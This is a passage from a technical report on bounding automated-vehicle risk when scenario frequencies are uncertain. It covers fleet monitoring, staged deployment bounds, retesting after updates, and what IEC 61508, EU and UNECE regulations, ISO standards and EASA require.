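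Haensel and colleagues used 200 classes and simulated a fleet that moves between two cities with different street patterns, using maps of Chandigarh and Lübeck. The first city required almost no additional tests. The number rose during the move and fell again as the frequencies settled. Adding a fixed number of tests in each cycle was not always enough, so they also tried a combined strategy that adds more when the limit requires it.

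Adding new counts to old ones makes the estimate respond slowly to change. Suppose the manufacturer has a million scenarios from the old city, where 1% of cut-ins are close, and 3% are close in the new city. After 100,000 scenarios there, the combined estimate is only 1.2%, and after a million it is 2%. Giving more weight to recent data would speed this up, as Haensel and colleagues suggest for future work, but it leaves less data for estimating rare classes. New kinds of events are even harder to handle, because their model treats them as classes with a count of zero, which works only if someone has already defined a class they fit.

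### How much change a monitor can miss

Suppose a monitor counts one class of scenarios each month and raises an alarm if a count that high would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The table shows the smallest increase the monitor would detect within the month with 95% probability, assuming the scenarios are independent.

| Expected count per month | Alarm at | Increase caught with 95% probability |
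|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 9.2-fold |
| 10 | 19 | 2.7-fold |
| 100 | 125 | 1.44-fold |
| 1,000 | 1,075 | 1.13-fold |

If a class makes up one in a million scenarios and the fleet logs a million scenarios a month, the expected monthly count is 1. The monitor would then miss a threefold increase in about four months out of five. To catch a 44% increase reliably within a month, the fleet would have to log 100 million scenarios. Monitoring 1,000 classes would produce up to ten false alarms a month, and a stricter alarm would reduce that number but miss larger changes.

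A month without an alarm is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed. It's safer to use an upper confidence limit on the current frequency in the risk bound. If the class appeared once among the month's million scenarios, the 95% limit is 4.7 in a million.

These figures are for changes in how often scenarios occur. To detect a change in outcomes, the team has to count crashes or near misses, and crashes are rarer than the scenarios that lead to them. If a car's crash risk is 10⁻⁶ per scenario, a fleet that logs a million scenarios a month can expect about one crash a month, so the first row of the table applies.

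### Growing the fleet in stages

If a team can't show that the long-run risk is low enough, it can make a smaller claim about the near future. Bishop and colleagues calculate the probability that a fleet will have no mishap during its next period of operation, given a past period without one. The assessor states only a prior probability $a$ that the system has no dangerous faults at all. If the future period is $k$ times as long as the past one, the probability of no mishap is at least

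$$\min_{0\le y\le 1}\;\frac{a+(1-a)\,y^{k+1}}{a+(1-a)\,y}$$

where $y$ is the probability that a faulty system would have survived the past period. The worst case lies between the extremes. A very dangerous system would probably have failed already, and a nearly perfect one will probably survive the next period too. With $a=0.9$ and $k=5$, the minimum is 94%.

The table gives the length of future operation that one mishap-free year supports with 95% confidence. If production is constant, the fleet grows and each year contains more driving than the last. Total driving grows with the square of time, so the supported period is $\sqrt{k+1}-1$ years instead of the $k$ years for a fleet of constant size.

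| Prior probability of no dangerous faults | Constant fleet | Fleet growing through constant production |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 5 years | 1.45 years |
| 82% | 1 year | 0.41 years |
| 50% | 0.2 years | 0.10 years |
| 10% | 0.04 years | 0.02 years |

A manufacturer that expands faster uses up the supported driving sooner. In the first row, doubling production after five years would shorten the supported period from 7.2 years to 5.8.

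The argument no longer holds after a single mishap, because a mishap proves that the system has a fault. Bishop and colleagues find this acceptable early on, when an adequately safe vehicle should have no accidents, but not for a large fleet, which will eventually have some even if it is safe enough. They also doubt that anyone could justify a high prior probability of zero faults for a complex car that relies on machine learning. Such a prior is more plausible for a simple safety monitor on a truck in a mine. For complex systems, they suggest a prior belief that the failure probability is very small, which gives similar results as long as the future period is short.

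The calculation assumes that the vehicle and its use stay the same, but staged deployment often moves vehicles to new places. The calculation can still be used if there is a limit on how much the danger increases. If a mile in the new city is at most three times as dangerous as a mile in the old one, each future mile counts as roughly three old ones, and the five years in the first row become about 20 months. The belief that the system has no dangerous faults must also hold for scenarios that occur only in the new city.

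### After a software update

After an update, a team can often keep its logs but has to repeat its tests. He et al. suggest using importance sampling to keep simulated tests fast enough for frequent updates.

*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) directly tests a controller that switches between an ordinary policy and a safety filter. It fixes the combined policy, then runs it from $N$ random starting points drawn from the deployment distribution. If the policy fails $k$ times, the theorem describes the probability of a safe run by a beta distribution with parameters $N-k$ and $k+1$. With 3,000 runs and no failures, the 5th percentile of that distribution is 0.999, which agrees with the usual rule for failure-free tests. The next update to the policy requires another 3,000 runs.

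Evidence from road use takes longer to replace. Suppose a company with a constant fleet updates its software every 60 days and restarts its count of mishap-free days each time. If the prior probability that the new version has no dangerous faults is 92%, ten days without a mishap are enough to support use for the remaining 50 days with 95% confidence. If the prior probability is 50%, the company needs 50 mishap-free days to support use for the last ten with the same confidence.

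Bishop and colleagues mention that if the company can show that an update makes the car no less safe, it can count the old version's driving record as the new version's, and any error will be on the cautious side. But this is difficult to show for learned systems. Bishop and colleagues warn that attempts to repair these systems may make the failure probability rise and fall without lasting improvement.

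## What standards and regulators ask about the scenario distribution

An approval authority has to judge a manufacturer's evidence before release, usually without a long driving record. Its judgment therefore depends largely on whether the test scenarios match real ones, but the rules differ widely in how they address this.

### Equal distributions in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is a general safety standard for electronic and software-based protection systems. It permits a failure bound from failure-free tests under five conditions, which Bishop and Povyakalo list for systems that rarely have to act:

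1. The tests have the same distribution as the demands in operation.
2. The tests are independent of each other.
3. The testers have an adequate way to detect any failure.
4. There are more than 100 tests.
5. The system passes all of them.

A reactor protection system meets most of these conditions easily. Its software restarts from the same state after every shutdown, so one test doesn't affect the next. Every simulated incident should end in a shutdown, which makes failures easy to recognize. The first condition is harder to meet because serious reactor incidents are too rare for anyone to measure their proportions well.

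The condition is strict equality, with no tolerance. The tolerance of a particular test campaign can be calculated, though. At Sizewell B, the 5,000 simulated demands were part of an independent programme that the British nuclear regulator required, and they supported a claim of 10⁻³. Suppose all 5,000 passed, and let $S$ be the largest factor by which any class of incident is more common in operation than in the tests. The bound for mismatched profiles is then

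$$R \le \frac{S\,\ln(1/\alpha)}{5000}$$

This stays below 10⁻³ for $S$ up to 1.67 at 95% confidence, but only up to 1.09 at 99%. At 99% confidence, the tests no longer support the claim if one class of incident is 10% more common than the engineers assumed.

### A number in a European footnote

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets the technical conditions for approving fully automated vehicles in the EU. It covers services in a predefined area, trips on a fixed route and automated parking. It was amended in March 2026 and remains in force.

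Its only numerical criterion for overall risk is in a footnote, which suggests 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation as an indicative figure for market introduction. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services. The footnote doesn't specify a confidence level. Because the figure is per hour, the equivalent rate per mile depends on the vehicle's average speed, and therefore on where it drives. The rate is 0.4 fatalities per 100 million miles at an average of 25 mph and 0.17 at 60 mph.

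Showing a fatality rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour with 95% confidence from driving data alone would take 30 million hours without a fatality. The EU's small-series scheme limits most fully automated vehicle types to 1,500 registrations a year. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles working 18 hours a day would need three years to drive that many hours. A manufacturer that wants to demonstrate this rate before launch therefore has to rely on simulation, which depends on an estimated scenario distribution.

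The regulation requires evidence for the assumptions behind test scenarios, such as data collection campaigns, accident records and studies of real driving behaviour. It also warns against limiting critical scenarios to values already found in databases. These provisions help a manufacturer choose a realistic range of scenarios, but that range doesn't show how often each scenario occurs. The regulation doesn't require manufacturers to state the scenario distribution or keep its error below a limit.

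### No worse than a human driver in each scenario

The manufacturer must also show that the system doesn't increase risk compared with manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. This second requirement reduces the need to know how often scenarios occur.

Let $h_i$ be the probability that a human driver crashes in a scenario of class $i$, and $r_i$ the same probability for the automated vehicle. If $r_i \le h_i$ in every class, then

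$$\sum_i w_i r_i \;\le\; \sum_i w_i h_i$$

for any class frequencies $w_i$. An error in the frequencies can't reverse the comparison, although it still changes the absolute risk on both sides.

The argument assumes that both drivers face the same mix of scenarios within each class and meet each class equally often, and either assumption could be wrong. For example, an automated vehicle that brakes unexpectedly could do no worse than a human once another car is about to hit it from behind, but get into that situation more often.

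If human drivers crash in one scenario out of 100,000 in some class, the manufacturer needs about 300,000 failure-free tests in that class to show with 95% confidence that its system crashes less often. Fifty such classes would require 15 million tests. This is feasible in a simulator but not on a test track, so the system-model error remains.

The regulation also sets pass-or-fail limits for some scenarios. When another vehicle cuts in and the closing speed is 60 km/h, most automated vehicles must avoid a collision if the time to collision is above 1.64 seconds, a gap of about 27 metres. The limit applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. A vehicle that meets the limit may still crash in closer cut-ins, and how often it crashes depends on how common those cut-ins are.

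Parking has a stricter rule. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the earlier regulation to prepare for automated valet parking in unlimited numbers. These systems may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles that cut in, cross or stand in their path. Because this requirement covers every case, it doesn't depend on a scenario distribution. The requirement is more realistic in a car park than on a road, because a manufacturer can lower the speed until the car can stop in time. The amendment left the 10⁻⁷ footnote unchanged.

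### Uncertainty in simulated results

The European rules come closest to addressing environment error in their section on simulation. The manufacturer has to describe the uncertainty in the input data, in the model's parameters and in its structure, and carry all three through the simulation to find the uncertainty in the results. It must give a distribution or a confidence interval for any important parameter that can't be determined exactly. It may also have to add a safety margin, depending on the result.

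Such an analysis could produce risk intervals like those in the TNO study of cruise control. For uncertainty about the model's structure, the regulation suggests comparing different modelling approaches. TNO later compared two density estimates and found a 40-fold difference in collision probability, which shows how large this uncertainty can be.

The regulation doesn't specify the size of the margin or the confidence it should provide. It is also unclear whether the analysis has to include scenario frequencies. Most of the section is about whether simulated sensors, vehicles and surroundings behave like real ones. A manufacturer could validate all of these thoroughly and still simulate cut-ins at the wrong rate.

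The approval authority may also set minimum thresholds for test coverage, but these don't bound the risk without scenario frequencies.

### What manufacturers report after approval

The European rules make monitoring mandatory. Manufacturers must report safety-critical events without delay and certain other problems within a month. Once a year they must submit figures per hour or per kilometre and show that these are consistent with the safety performance assessed before launch. They must also report newly identified scenarios that matter for safety.

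Most of the listed events are crashes, faults and other problems. The list doesn't include how often the vehicles met ordinary scenarios such as cut-ins or crossing pedestrians, although those counts would allow a much earlier test of the estimated distribution. At the indicative rate, 1,500 vehicles working 18 hours a day would cause about one fatality a year, and a yearly check would usually miss a threefold increase in that rate. Less serious crashes are more common and would reveal a problem earlier, but only if they increase along with fatal ones.

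### The United Nations regulation

According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted a broader regulation on automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) sent the draft, numbered 185, to the member countries of the underlying agreement. It counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object, so although it was not yet in force in early December, it could take effect at the end of January 2027. A parallel Global Technical Regulation has similar aims and, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), combines virtual, track and road tests with monitoring after deployment.

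According to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the two drafts rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says the draft global regulation doesn't set a single performance threshold. UN News (2026) reports that simulation tools must meet credibility criteria.

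Under this approach, the manufacturer can make a claim about average risk or claim that the vehicle does at least as well as a human in every class of scenario. The first claim requires scenario frequencies and some account of their errors, which the second needs much less. An assessor therefore has to identify which claim the safety case makes before judging the data behind it.

GlobalAutoRegs lists several remaining tasks, including a common taxonomy for describing design domains and improvements to the safety-case and monitoring requirements. Without common definitions, two manufacturers can report different frequencies of "heavy rain" for the same city. Guidance on interpreting the rules is still a draft, and the UN working group expected a vote on it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

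### Representative data in the ISO standards

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though nothing is broken, such as when low sun dazzles a camera. It classifies scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and developers must make both the known and unknown hazardous groups small enough. Developers set acceptance criteria and validation targets, and they must watch for new hazards once the system is in use. The standard sets no general limit on the error in scenario frequencies. Assessors are expected to know this field under the European regulation, which still refers to the standard's preliminary version.

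ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), which covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, comes closer to addressing the scenario distribution. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report that it lists nine desirable properties of data. One is representativeness, meaning that the distribution of the data corresponds, without bias, to the environment they are meant to capture. The standard leaves the boundaries between scenario categories to more specialized standards or to expert judgement.

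Those category boundaries affect the measured distance. Suppose a log contains 10,000 independent scenarios drawn from the right distribution. By chance alone, its total variation distance from that distribution averages about 0.02 with 32 equally common categories and about 0.13 with 1,000. The log would pass a fixed limit of 0.05 in the first case and might fail it in the second, so a limit on the distance means little unless the categories are also specified.

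ISO 34503, rather than ISO/PAS 8800, separates the design domain from the conditions a vehicle actually meets. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues compare test data with real use only where the domain and those conditions overlap. That is sensible for judging a test suite, but a risk bound must also include the conditions met outside the domain. If one scenario in 10,000 lies outside the domain and the car fails in 1% of such scenarios, they add 10⁻⁶ to its risk of failure per scenario. The European rules require a vehicle to recognize when it is leaving its domain and to stop safely, and they require manufacturers to report operation outside it. Both requirements provide evidence about this part of the risk.

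### Aviation

In aviation, as early as 2021, *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, by the certification working group of the French-Canadian research project DEEL, listed the link between probabilities in a dataset and probabilities in operation as an open challenge.

In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) treats a dataset as representative if its main characteristics are distributed similarly to those of the real inputs. EASA also says applicants should quantify how well a model's performance carries over to new data. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, a first step from guidance towards rules.

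These requirements leave the hardest part of the challenge unresolved. A guarantee for new data usually assumes that they come from the same distribution as the old data, as the PAC-Bayes bounds for robots do. "Similar" distributions would have to be extremely similar to support a threshold of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, unless the applicant can bound the density ratio for the inputs that cause failures.

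### What an assessor could ask for

An assessor could ask for the source of each frequency, an interval around it, and the share of the final bound that comes from environment error. The methods for bounding risk already provide all three.

The description of the data source should state which vehicles, places and seasons the log covers, and whether recording was continuous or began only when a driver braked hard. It should also state whether the manufacturer used the same data to build the simulator and to check it, because this can hide a bias shared by the simulator and the check.

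The table gives an example of the other two for a car with three classes of dangerous scenario and 10,000 hours of logs. Each frequency limit holds with 99% confidence, assuming independent events. The three limits on crash probability come from simulation and hold together with 98% confidence, so the final bound holds with 95% confidence.

| Scenario class | Times logged | Upper limit per hour | Limit on crash probability | Crashes per hour, logged frequency | Crashes per hour, upper limit |
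|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | 50,000 | 5.05 | 10⁻⁸ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Pedestrian steps out | 400 | 0.045 | 10⁻⁶ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Wrong-way driver | 1 | 0.00066 | 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Total | | | | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |

Uncertain frequencies account for 38% of the bound, and nine tenths of that comes from wrong-way drivers, who appear only once in the log. More data on cut-ins would barely help. Logging ten times as many hours, with the same rates, would reduce the 38% to about 11%. The manufacturer could also improve how the car handles wrong-way drivers, which would make their frequency matter less.

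The table still needs an allowance for a wrong mix of scenarios within each class, and a row for scenarios that nobody has listed. That row would be the hardest to fill in, because the log can only bound the rate of an unseen event at about three per 10,000 hours. After approval, the manufacturer could update the counts in its yearly report, which already includes hourly rates for other events during operation.
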